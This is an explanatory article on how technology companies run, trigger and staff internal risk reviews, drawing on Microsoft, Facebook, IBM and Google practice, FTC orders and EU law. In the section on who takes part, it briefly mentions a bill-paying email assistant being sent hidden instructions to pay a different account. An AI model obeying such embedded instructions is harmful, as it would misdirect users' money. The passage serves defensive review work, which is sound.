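# Internal risk reviews of technology products: how companies run them, pilot them and revise them

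## What an internal risk review is

An internal risk review is a company's examination of a specific product or change before release, to determine what harm it could do and whether it should ship as it is, ship with changes, or wait. The decision is recorded. The product team built the product and wants to release it. The reviewers, who assess its risks, are not responsible for building it and usually come from security, privacy, legal, policy or ethics staff. A company that runs reviews more than occasionally also needs a review framework, which is a set of standing rules for what triggers a review, who takes part, what they examine and who decides.

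Large companies run these reviews routinely and in large numbers. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also counts more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", its term for AI that could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, safety or human rights.

In an internal risk review, someone outside the product team examines a specific product or change before release, and someone makes a decision and writes it down. A general debate about whether to sell facial recognition doesn't count, because it isn't about a specific product or change.

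*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a fairly clear example of an internal risk review, Microsoft's Final Security Review. A central security team, independent of the developers, judges whether the software is secure enough to release to customers. The product team fills in a questionnaire and sits for an interview. The reviewers recheck bugs that were first flagged as security problems and later dismissed, and they check the software against newly reported weaknesses in similar products. For a major version, they also try to break into the software.

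Lipner and Howard add that the review gives the product team and top management a picture of how well the software is likely to withstand attack, and is "not simply a pass/fail exercise". So the reviewers need not be the people who decide whether to release the product, but someone has to make that decision on the record so that others can later reconstruct why it was released.

Processes with all four features of a review go by different names. Microsoft calls them "pre-release reviews". *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), an analysis for the advocacy group EPIC, uses "risk assessments" for much the same process, in which people from several disciplines examine legal, ethical, privacy and security risks before launch, and the company then either reduces the risks or changes course. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020)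 calls its version an "internal audit", although it takes place before launch and can lead a company to abandon the product.

### What a review is not

An impact assessment is a document that sets out whom a product may affect, how it may harm them and what the company will do about it. A review may draw on one. In the scheme of Raji and colleagues, for example, a social impact assessment informs the reviewers' ethical judgement of the product. But a company can write an excellent impact assessment and still ship the product unchanged, without anyone making a decision based on it.

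Red teaming (people or tools deliberately trying to make a product fail or cause harm) and model evaluation (structured tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves) supply evidence for a risk review. If testers find that a classifier makes more mistakes on one group of people than on another, the company still has to decide how close to equal the error rates must be before the product can ship. Raji and colleagues raise this question, and more testing can't answer it because it depends on what the company is willing to tolerate. Red teaming and review also seem to be separate at Microsoft, where the central AI Red Team ran a little over 100 operations in a year, compared with the nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews. Even if each operation covered several products, most reviews presumably relied on other evidence.

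An audit, in the ordinary sense, checks whether people followed the rules. The software standard that Raji and colleagues cite defines it as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans and procedures. An auditor might take fifty finished reviews and check whether each had a reviewer from outside the product team. This kind of audit examines how the reviews were done, usually well after the products have shipped.

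A research ethics board protects people who take part in studies. It decides whether a study may go ahead, not whether a product may ship, and its authority may not extend to a company's internal research. Facebook ran an experiment on its users' emotions in 2012, and Cornell University's board concluded that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. The editor of the journal that published the results explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that the journal normally requires authors to follow the US federal rules on human research, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow them when it collected the data.

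Finally, an incident review starts after something has gone wrong. It comes too late to inform the decision to release the product, but its findings can change how the company reviews the next one.

### Two hard cases

A checklist that the product team fills in and no one else reads isn't an internal risk review, even though it concerns a specific product, comes before release and leaves a record. A review needs someone outside the team to look, because a team that has overlooked a problem in its product will tend to overlook it on the form too. The checklist still has value. Raji and colleagues note that aerospace engineers use checklists widely because they improve safety, and advise asking designers to describe how they assessed a risk, since yes/no questions invite box-ticking.

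It is less clear whether a product has been reviewed when software processes the form. At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of fact-based questions about a planned release, and the system automatically directs them to the requirements that fit its level of risk. The form is the first step of a review if an expert then examines the case. But if the answers clear a product for release and no one outside the team looks at it, the company has sorted the product without reviewing it. There may be good reasons to let minor changes through this way, but the company shouldn't count them as reviews.

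A meeting can be a review even if the company has already fixed the launch date, since most products have a planned date long before they are finished. But the people in the meeting must still be able to change something, such as by moving the date, dropping a feature or attaching a condition. Such a review may be weak, because every change is harder to make than it would have been a few months earlier. If the participants can't change anything, the meeting is a briefing, even if the company calls it a review, and the written "decision" records one that somebody else made beforehand.

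Lipner and Howard describe an arrangement at Microsoft that avoids the worst of this problem. The Final Security Review takes place two to six months before the software is complete, when the code is stable enough to examine and there is still time to repair it. During planning, the security team also assigns each product an adviser, called the "security buddy", who stays until release and warns the product's managers if the security work falls behind. The stated aim is to avoid late surprises.

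### The path of one case

Companies divide up the work differently, but a complete case passes through six steps:

1. Intake: the product team describes what it wants to release, for whom, and with what data.
2. Triage: someone, or some system, sorts the release by likely risk, so that it gets a suitable depth of review.
3. Assessment: reviewers work out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, drawing on documents, interviews and tests.
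4. Mitigation: the product team changes the product to make the harms less likely or less severe.
5. Decision: a person or group with the authority to do so approves the release, approves it with conditions, or holds it back, and records why.
6. Follow-up: the company checks that the product team met the conditions, and watches for harms the review missed.

The order is tidier on paper than in practice. A mitigation can create a new risk, which sends the case back to assessment.

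Raji and colleagues invent a case that helps explain the vocabulary. A company called Happy-Go-Lucky wants its photo booths to take a picture automatically whenever a customer smiles. The reviewers notice risks more serious than a disappointed customer. The detector will fail more often for people whose expressions differ from those in the training photographs, including some autistic people and people from cultures where it isn't customary to smile at a camera. The booth also collects images of faces, which are sensitive data.

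A mitigation is a change meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Here the developers could retrain the detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off until a customer agrees to it on the screen, and tell customers how the company stores their pictures. The retrained detector would still miss some smiles. The risk that remains once the mitigations are in place is called the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is tolerable. A launch condition is a requirement that the product team must meet before release or soon after it, such as "Ship once the consent screen works." "Look into fairness" isn't really a launch condition, because no one could say when the team had met it.

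The second invented client wants software to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that would have recovered, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Raji and colleagues suggest that if the team can't carry out the mitigations needed in such a dangerous setting, the project may stall or the company may cancel it instead of approving it with conditions.

### Where the practice came from

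Software security provided an early model. Microsoft launched its Trustworthy Computing initiative in January 2002, as malicious software spread among home computers newly connected to the internet. Early that year its developers held a "security push" on Windows Server 2003, a concentrated round of code review and testing near the end of the project. Lipner and Howard say the timing was a historical accident, since the product had already reached that stage when the decision came. Microsoft kept scheduling pushes late because testers could then work on both the finished version and old code carried over from earlier ones. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner recalls that the full set of rules, the Security Development Lifecycle, followed in July 2004. Microsoft still uses the lifecycle, which it says it first made mandatory in 2004.

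Privacy reviews developed at the same time, partly under legal pressure. By October 2014 Facebook already had a "privacy cross-functional review for products and research", according to *Research at Facebook* by its chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2014). In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a $5 billion penalty against the company for violating a 2012 privacy order (FTC (2019)). The settlement required Facebook to review every new or modified product, service or practice before implementing it, and to document its decisions about users' privacy. A judge entered the order on April 23, 2020, according to the FTC.

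Facebook's review of research grew out of an experiment. For one week in January 2012, its researchers withheld some friends' posts containing positive or negative words from the news feeds of 689,003 people, to see whether the tone of those people's own posts changed. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. The paper appeared in June 2014 and caused an outcry over consent. In July the journal's editor, Inder Verma, published an expression of concern that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

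That October Schroepfer conceded that the study would have benefited from review by "a wider and more senior group of people", and announced a panel to provide it. The panel would review proposals that focused on particular groups of people or on deeply personal matters such as emotions. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, describes the process two years later. Every project went first to a research lead, an expert in the subject with training in research ethics, who could quickly approve a routine test such as a change in a button's colour. The lead sent more delicate proposals to a group of five, and research began only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and the possible downsides had been addressed. Both accounts come from the company and describe the rules, but neither gives the number of proposals that the group turned down.

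AI brought the next wave. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) starts its literature search in 2018, on the grounds that most technology companies became active in responsible AI that year. This is a reason for the start date rather than a finding, but it is consistent with the 161 studies collected, the earliest of which date from 2019. Microsoft's count of sensitive-use cases also starts from 2019. It had passed 1,900 by mid-2026, with nearly a quarter of the cases coming from the previous twelve months.

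By January 2020, companies were publishing statements of AI principles, which critics called vague and hard to enforce. That month, Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed examining a company's products against its own principles. Their review process has five stages, which they abbreviate as SMACTR.

In scoping, the auditors read the product team's plans, look for similar products that have already caused trouble, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly touch the system at this stage. In mapping, they find out who built which part, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. In artifact collection, they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, and sometimes make them write the missing ones. For the photo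 booth, the record of the training data shows that about 78 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. In testing, the auditors feed the system inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In reflection, they compare the results with the principles, draw up a mitigation plan with the engineers, and compile a history of the design and a final report for the company's leaders.

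This is still useful as a description of what careful reviewers might do, but it is weak evidence that the method works, because both worked cases are imaginary. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company whose products they examine, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Their sequence begins after someone has decided that an audit is necessary. They set aside how a company should choose which systems to examine as a separate and equally important problem.

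## Which products are reviewed, and how deeply

Any company that runs risk reviews has to choose which products to examine, because no company has enough reviewers to study every change. A large company may change its products thousands of times a year, and most of those changes, such as a new icon or a faster search index, are unlikely to harm anyone.

A review framework therefore needs a trigger, which is a condition that brings a release into the process, as well as triage.

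An event, such as a product release, can trigger a review regardless of what the product does. The trigger can also be what people will use the product for, such as deciding who gets a loan, or what the product can do, such as sending emails without asking first. An event trigger is hard to avoid, but it also covers minor changes, such as new icons. A trigger based on use covers far fewer releases, but someone, often on the product team, has to work out how people will use the product.

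### Triage at Microsoft

Microsoft's short triage form uses factual questions that people who know little about AI risk can answer. To take an invented example, a product team can answer yes or no to "Does the product analyse video of public places?", while "Is the product high-risk?" requires a judgement that the team may not be able to make well.

In the past year Microsoft updated the rules that software uses to match the answers with requirements, and added quality checks on the results. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) separates core requirements, which apply to everything, from scenario requirements, which apply only to certain kinds of product. One set of scenario requirements covers agentic AI, which is software that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Another covers open-ended conversation with systems that remember their users.

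About 30 per cent of the nearly 2,500 generative AI cases that employees submitted between July 2025 and June 2026 involved agentic AI.

A smaller number of products go to closer review under the Sensitive Uses programme, which Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could lead to any of the following:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare;
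- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a safety alert system in a factory;
- a restriction or violation of people's human rights, as with cameras and image recognition in public spaces that could discourage people from assembling.

These criteria are about consequences, so it doesn't matter how sophisticated the technology is. A simple scoring formula could meet the first criterion if a hospital used it to rank patients. The criteria also cover misuse, so a product team can't avoid the review by saying the product isn't meant to be used that way.

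The programme received about 450 cases in those same twelve months, out of some 1,900 since 2019. More than 30 per cent of those 450 concerned agents or other software that acts with some autonomy. None of the three criteria mentions agents, yet Microsoft writes that Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and schedule meetings for office workers, qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities. The reviewers may think an agent could plausibly cause one of the listed harms, or they may take on anything powerful and unfamiliar. Either way, a new capability now triggers a review in practice. Microsoft also started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to examine capabilities that its formal policy may not yet address.

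Nearly 30 per cent of the Sensitive Uses cases were custom systems. About a fifth of these were in healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth in financial services. A company that reviewed only its standard products would miss such cases, because customers can use the same image-recognition software for different purposes, such as to count parcels or monitor crowds.

Triage also determines who tests a product for faults. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), if a product isn't designated high-risk, the team that builds it generally does the manual red teaming, and the company checks that work when it assesses whether the product is ready to launch. The central AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, tests high-risk products. So if triage wrongly puts a dangerous product in the lower tier, the people who built it and want to release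 it will also test it.

Microsoft's Copilot Health, which answers health questions using people's medical records and data from wearable devices, received an unusually thorough evaluation that no company could repeat for 2,500 releases a year. It went through a Sensitive Use review because health information is sensitive. The product team ran large-scale automated tests that clinical and safety experts had helped design, and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries helped evaluate the product, along with members of the public. Microsoft released it to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

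The published volumes show how many cases reached the experts, but not how many others should have, or how many products changed because of a review.

### When the law requires an assessment first

A law or a regulator's order requires companies to review some releases. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2012 order against Facebook called for a privacy programme covering the "development and management of current and future products and services" (FTC, 2024). The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) is much more specific and sets two levels of review.

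The lower level is the privacy review that every new or modified product must undergo. It covers the risks to privacy, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. The company must then record whether it approved, conditionally approved or rejected the change.

If the change presents a "material risk", the company must also write a fuller report, called a Privacy Review Statement. The order gives examples of what counts:

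- a completely new product that has never had a privacy review;
- a material change in how the company collects, uses or shares information, including sharing it with another company that Facebook owns;
- a product for minors;
- a product that involves health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information.

The statement has to list any other known safeguards the company rejected and give the reason for each rejection. This record is useful if someone asks, after an incident, whether the company knew of a safer design.

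The FTC's order covers only privacy. If a change to a news feed made it more upsetting for teenagers, the company would have to review what the change did with their data, but not the distress it caused. A duty to review everything also doesn't guarantee good reviews. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, an independent assessor examined the programme's first months, up to April 2021, and found that the key foundations were in place but "substantial additional work" was still necessary. The FTC then proposed to bar the company from releasing anything new or modified until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps.

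European law reaches many more companies. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to assess the impact of its plans to process personal data before it starts, if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Three kinds of processing always require an assessment: systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of especially sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. An organisation that finds a high risk it can't reduce must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

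Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic" risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The European Commission is investigating whether X met this duty. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that people had extensively used Grok, an AI tool on the platform, to produce nude images of women and children. The Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, including whether X had sent it a risk assessment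 report before deploying them. The law lets the platform judge first whether a new function will have a critical impact, so the Commission is partly checking X's decision about whether a review was needed after the fact.

The EU's AI Act will require more, but most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to technical standards not being ready.

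When the rules apply, Article 9 will require the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* sets out the steps. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then adopt measures against them and test the system before putting it on the market, using metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The residual risk must be one the provider judges acceptable.

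Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned providers from marketing AI systems intended to make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that wasn't built for this purpose if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The maker of an image generator would probably need something like an internal risk review to know whether it complied, though the ban doesn't mention one.

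### How many risky releases slip through

Suppose a company makes 20,000 product changes a year, of which 200 are high-risk. Its triage catches 95 per cent of the high-risk changes and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the others. People review every flagged change, and the rest ship without human review.

| | Flagged for people | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk changes | 190 | 10 | 200 |
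| Other changes | 990 | 18,810 | 19,800 |
| Total | 1,180 | 18,820 | 20,000 |

Only about one in six of the 1,180 cases that reviewers get is high-risk, because harmless changes are so much more common that even a small error rate flags many of them. After five false alarms in a row, a reviewer may well start to skim.

Meanwhile, 10 high-risk changes ship without anyone outside the product team looking at them. The company could catch more by loosening its rules. If it caught 99 per cent of the high-risk changes but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the others, it would miss 2 changes instead of 10, but the reviewers would have 2,178 cases. That is about 125 extra reviews for each extra high-risk change caught, which might be worthwhile if the missed change could kill someone but not if it could only embarrass the company.

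In practice, the company wouldn't know it had missed 10 high-risk changes, because it only learns the true risk of the changes that people examine. It could check by having experts fully review a random sample of the cleared changes. If they reviewed 200, each would have a 10 in 18,820 chance of being high-risk, so the chance of finding at least one would be about 1 − (1 − 10/18,820)²⁰⁰, or 10 per cent.

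A clean audit would therefore be weak evidence that triage works. If triage caught only half of the high-risk changes and missed 100, an audit of 200 cleared cases would find none of them about 35 per cent of the time. The experts would need to review about 1,260 cleared cases, more than a full year's ordinary workload, for a 50 per cent chance of finding one of the original 10, and nearly 4,900 for a 95 per cent chance.

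The company would do better to concentrate the audit where it expects mistakes. If 8 of the 10 missed changes are among the 1,000 cleared cases closest to the threshold, auditing 200 of those cases would have about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one missed change. The company should still draw some cases at random from the rest, because it could be wrong about where the mistakes are. It can also trace incidents back to the triage answers, although this finds mistakes only after they have caused harm.

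Some kinds of release are likely to be missed in triage for specific reasons, although everything above assumes that triage mistakes are more or less accidental.

### Cases that triage handles badly

A messaging app could become a live tracker over four releases. The first records each user's rough location to choose the right language. The second keeps the location for thirty days to help engineers trace faults. The third shows each user's city to their friends. The fourth makes the location exact and refreshes it every few minutes, so an abusive partner could use the app to follow someone. A triage question about new types of data would catch only the first release, when the app used location only to choose a language.

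The product team may not have meant to hide anything, since software teams normally release work in small pieces. The problem comes from comparing each change with the version just before it. Comparing each release at triage with the last version that a reviewer examined in full would show how much the product had changed by the fourth release. The company could also review what the product team plans to build over the next six months.

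Legal triggers have a similar weakness when they depend on the size of a change. The FTC's 2020 order requires a privacy review for every modification but a fuller report only for material ones, so a company could avoid the report by splitting a feature into pieces that each look immaterial. The AI Act's rules will cover most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. A provider could make ten modest changes and argue each time that the change wasn't significant.

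A harmless feature can also become dangerous when combined with another. Facebook launched Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13, in December 2017, and told parents that children could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved. The main Messenger app let users add people to a video call already in progress. From November 2018, according to the FTC, a coding error kept the safeguards in Messenger Kids from working with such calls, so children could end up on group calls with people their parents hadn't approved. Facebook fixed the error in January 2019.

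The FTC's account shows why a form about one product at a time can miss the danger, though it doesn't establish how Facebook had triaged either product and so doesn't prove a triage failure. Someone describing the call feature could truthfully have answered that it was for adults and that adding a friend to a call was routine. To catch the problem, the company would need a record of which products connect to each other and what it has promised users about each. A change to a shared feature could then trigger a check of every product that relies on it. Microsoft acknowledges that evaluations of individual models and static assessments are less effective at catching interactions across a system, and says its inventories of AI models and services help it review components. But when agents choose their own tools, nobody can list all the combinations in advance, so some checking has to happen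 after release.

The hardest case may be a product team that describes its own product too favourably. The team knows the product best and usually fills in the form, but it also wants to ship. It might describe a tool that ranks job applicants as one that "helps recruiters organise their inbox", and everyone on the team might believe that description.

Questions of fact help here, because it is harder to slant the answer to "Does the product put people in order?" than the answer to "Does the product affect life opportunities?" It also helps that Microsoft includes foreseeable misuse. The AI Act gives providers more room in deciding whether an AI system counts as a safety component of a larger product. That depends partly on the system's intended purpose, which the provider determines, as the European Union's 2026 amendment explains. Providers can also decide that a system is exempt from the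 high-risk rules, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Cooley notes that they must still register the system in an EU database, so regulators can at least see who has claimed the exemption.

Suppose that 40 of the invented company's 200 high-risk changes come from teams that play down the risk, and that triage catches only half of those 40. The number that slip through then rises from 10 to 28. Auditors who only reread the forms won't find the extra 18, however many forms they sample, because the forms look fine. To find them, auditors have to open the product, check what data it collects and talk to someone who uses it. The FTC applied the same principle in its order on Facebook, under which the outside assessor of the company's privacy programme may not base findings primarily on "assertions or attestations" by management.

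## Who takes part in a review

A product team can unintentionally describe its product too favourably, so people outside the team need to examine it. But lawyers, engineers and ethicists can also be influenced by their jobs and bosses, and each tends to notice the harms their own work deals with.

Suppose a company has built an assistant that reads people's email, finds the bills and offers to pay them. (The product and its numbers are invented.)

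### What each function sees and overlooks

Product managers decide what a product should do and coordinate the people who build it. They know why people would want the assistant. They may also know that half of the people who tried it had paid a late fee in the past year, so holding it back has a downside that reviewers easily forget. But their careers depend on releases. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) quotes a product manager who said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

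Engineers can tell the reviewers that the bill-paying assistant misreads the amount on one bill in 500, and that it does worst on scanned paper bills. They are less likely to know what a wrong payment does to someone with $40 in the bank. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), Deng, Yildirim and colleagues report a software engineer's complaint that technical staff judge their models by the output "without thinking about how [these models] interact with real customers".

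Security staff think about how someone could attack the assistant. A criminal could send it a fake bill, or an email with hidden instructions to pay a different account. Because of this focus, security staff may have little to add about cases where the assistant works as designed but causes problems, such as when it pays for a gym membership the day before the rent is due.

A privacy reviewer would ask why the assistant has to read every email to find the bills, and how long it keeps medical emails. Privacy law gives these questions legal weight, but it can also lead reviewers to treat consent and deletion as the whole problem and overlook the risk that the assistant could empty a user's account even if it keeps their data private.

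Lawyers know what the company has promised its customers and who would have to cover a mistaken payment. Their job is to protect the company, which usually, but not always, protects customers too. For example, a clause in the terms of service that makes customers bear the loss would reduce the company's legal risk without preventing any mistaken payments.

Policy staff deal with governments and campaign groups, so they may be the only people in the review who know, for example, that a regulator is already worried about automatic payments. They may also judge a harm by how much attention it would get, so a scandal involving a hundred people can seem more urgent to them than a small loss to a hundred thousand who never complain.

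Ethics or responsible AI staff can ask questions that no other function is responsible for, such as whether the assistant's mistakes fall mostly on the people least able to bear them. But they often need the product team's goodwill to get anything done. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research which found that company ethicists spend much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources. Someone in that position might well object only in the worst cases.

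User researchers watch people use the product. They might find that by the second week most people tap "approve" without reading the amount, so the safeguard everyone else was counting on doesn't work. However, they mostly study customers, and the assistant also affects people who never use it, such as a partner who shares the bank account. One designer in the study by Deng and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a list, open to several AI teams, of people the system might affect even though they never used it.

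Outside specialists know things that nobody at the company knows. If the company is reviewing an assistant that pays users' bills, a debt adviser could explain that the order of payment matters a lot, because missing the rent is far worse than missing a credit card payment. But the adviser sees only what the company chooses to show, and may hold back criticism in the hope of being hired again.

The worst problem with this assistant spans several functions. If 200,000 customers each receive ten bills a month, an error rate of one in 500 means 4,000 wrong amounts a month. The engineer knows the error rate, the user researcher knows that customers won't catch the errors, and the debt adviser knows what happens to the tenants among those customers. Nine reviewers signing off separately could easily miss the problem, because each would see only a part that seemed tolerable.

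### Getting the functions to work together

The 2023 study by Deng and colleagues predates today's large generative AI review programmes, but it is still a useful account of how staff do this work when their company hasn't arranged it. The researchers interviewed 17 people and then ran five workshops. In total, 23 people from 17 companies took part. All of them had already worked with other functions on fairness, so they were probably keener on such work than most of their colleagues.

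Some participants acted as translators. One product manager turned regular team meetings into "co-evaluation meetings", in which the whole team reviewed the model's false positives and false negatives and agreed on what fairness required at each step. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics through real situations.

Others attached their work to something the company already required, which Deng and colleagues call "piggybacking". A data scientist had written a checklist to help teams spot racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. The company already made every product team answer ten privacy questions before launching an AI feature, so the data scientist's team got the fairness questions added to that form. Nobody had to persuade teams to fill it in, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness.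 The data scientist still doubted that the arrangement would last, and wanted senior leaders to fund fairness work in its own right.

Participants also expressed fairness in numbers, because engineers took numbers seriously. One product manager scored features from 1 to 10 and found that engineers "just don't like low scores". Another admitted that the numbers left out much of what mattered about fairness.

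Much of this fairness work was unpaid or unnoticed. A machine learning engineer wrote training material in their spare time. When a designer scheduled a second fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the first one hadn't already given them the answer. Most of the employers didn't count fairness work in annual evaluations. A review that relies on such volunteers will probably get worse when they change jobs, which is a good reason for the framework to name the functions that must attend and give their staff time to do so.

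### When everyone assumes that someone else has checked

Involving more teams in a review can also make each team less careful. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, four-fifths of them in the technology industry. One said that many teams handle a product before it reaches the market, and added, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

Smith and colleagues call this diffused responsibility, and found it mainly at larger companies with specialised teams, which are also the companies most likely to have elaborate reviews. Earlier studies portrayed product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethicists saw them as the people to convince. The product managers saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that senior managers had set. An engineer may therefore leave a worry to the product manager, who leaves it to a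 director without telling them about it.

The researchers also surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. About 77 per cent said they or their teams had trouble because it wasn't clear what responsible use of generative AI looked like, and 37 per cent mentioned a lack of incentives. About 47 per cent had taken steps to protect data privacy, which one person can often do alone. Only 14 per cent had done adversarial testing or red teaming, which usually takes a budget and other people's time.

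Smith and colleagues found that the odds of adversarial testing were 14.44 times as high at companies with a generative AI policy as at companies without one. They write that good organisational conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 5 per cent of people at companies without a policy did such testing, multiplying the odds by 14.44 would raise the share to about 43 per cent, which is less than nine times as likely. We also don't know whether the policies caused the testing, since a company that worries about AI may write a policy and hire testers in the same year.

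The survey provides limited evidence about reviews because fewer than half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and people could qualify by using a chatbot at work, without building anything. All the answers are also self-reported. Google funded the research, and a large California technology company sent the interview invitation to its staff and partners on the understanding that it wouldn't see the data. The interviews show that diffused responsibility happens, but a sample of 25 people is too small to show how common it is.

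A company can reduce the risk that a reviewer's approval is taken to cover more than they checked by recording who checked what. An entry such as "Privacy: approved" may mean only that someone read the form. A more specific entry, such as "Ana Ruiz confirmed that the assistant removes deleted emails from its memory within 30 days", is hard to mistake for approval of the payment system.

### A central office, embedded reviewers or a board

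Reviewers in a central office see many products, so they can recognise faults they have seen before, and their bonuses don't depend on any single launch. But they are far from the work and may hear about a product late. A reviewer embedded in the product group might hear about a product while it is still a sketch and can be changed in an afternoon. But that reviewer spends time with the product team and may answer to the same manager, so may come to share the team's hopes for the launch. A board of senior people has authority and a broad view of the company, but it meets rarely and sees only the cases its local contacts send.

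Microsoft combines all three. Its Responsible AI Council, led by President Brad Smith and Chief Technology Officer Kevin Scott, holds quarterly oversight meetings. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Division-level leaders put policy changes into practice, and "champions" inside the product groups help teams day to day. The central Office of Responsible AI handles the sensitive uses. The council can't be examining those cases itself, because it would have to review more than 110 at each meeting. Its influence on any one product presumably depends on the division leaders and champions.

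IBM is closest to the model of a board with local contacts. It set up an AI Ethics Board in 2019 and has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. According to IBM (2024), "focal points" in the business units first review a proposed use of AI. They consider what data it relies on, who will use it and where, and whether someone could use it to cause harm. They reduce the risks they can and refer cases to the board when necessary. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board, whose members have included the heads of privacy and sustainability, researchers, a policy specialist and a manager of data and AI products.

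This arrangement depends heavily on the focal points, who work in the units that want to release the products and decide which cases the board hears. A focal point who had never come across a payment scam might approve the bill-paying assistant without sending it to the board. The board also appears to use past decisions to save time. IBM's *Governance and Enablement Officer* (2026), a job advertisement, lists "precedent-based guidance" for high-risk uses among the tools for speeding up approvals. Precedents make decisions more consistent, but they also carry any mistake in the first decision into later ones.

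Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes separate review processes for AI models and for the applications built on them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications go through central risk reviews by experts and several launch forums. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. The council makes recommendations about the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people) rather than about individual launches.

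Companies can reasonably review models separately from the applications that use them, since an expert on training models may know little about shopping apps. But the model's reviewers might expect each application to filter out dangerous answers, while the application's reviewers assume that the model already refuses to give them. The two groups need to agree in writing on who deals with each risk.

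These are companies' descriptions of their own structures, and they don't show which arrangement catches more problems. A company that can afford it should probably embed its reviewers in product teams but let the central office decide their pay and promotion. The reviewers would then hear about products early without depending on the people whose launches they might delay.

### Whether outsiders should take part

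A company can ask outside experts for advice, or it can give people whom the product may harm a say in the decision.

The largest AI companies now commonly consult outside experts. Over the past year Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that know about severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to its Gemini 3 model and obtained assessments from independent evaluators. Few companies could employ a specialist in every danger, and outside experts can sign a confidentiality agreement and work to a deadline. But the company picks the experts, decides what to ask them and is usually free to ignore their answers.

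Ordinary users can contribute knowledge too. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which everyday users found failures that experts had overlooked, especially ones that appear only in particular situations. It also describes a 2021 "bias bounty", in which Twitter invited the public to look for bias in the software that cropped its users' pictures. This is a cheap way to find faults, but the participants are still only testers, and the company alone decides what to do about what they find.

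The argument for giving affected people a say is that they have a claim to help decide whether a risk to them is worth taking, even if they tell the reviewers nothing new. A tenant who could lose their home because of a wrong payment has such a claim. If the company asked ten people who had fallen behind on bills what worried them, it would only be consulting them. It could give them a say by agreeing not to let the assistant pay rent automatically until they accepted the safeguards.

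Microsoft's work with teenagers is closer to consultation, since they don't vote on whether a product ships. The company hears from them through a youth council, and they help write guidance on AI companions "by teens, for teens" in workshops with a partner called Cyberlite. Their involvement may well improve the guidance.

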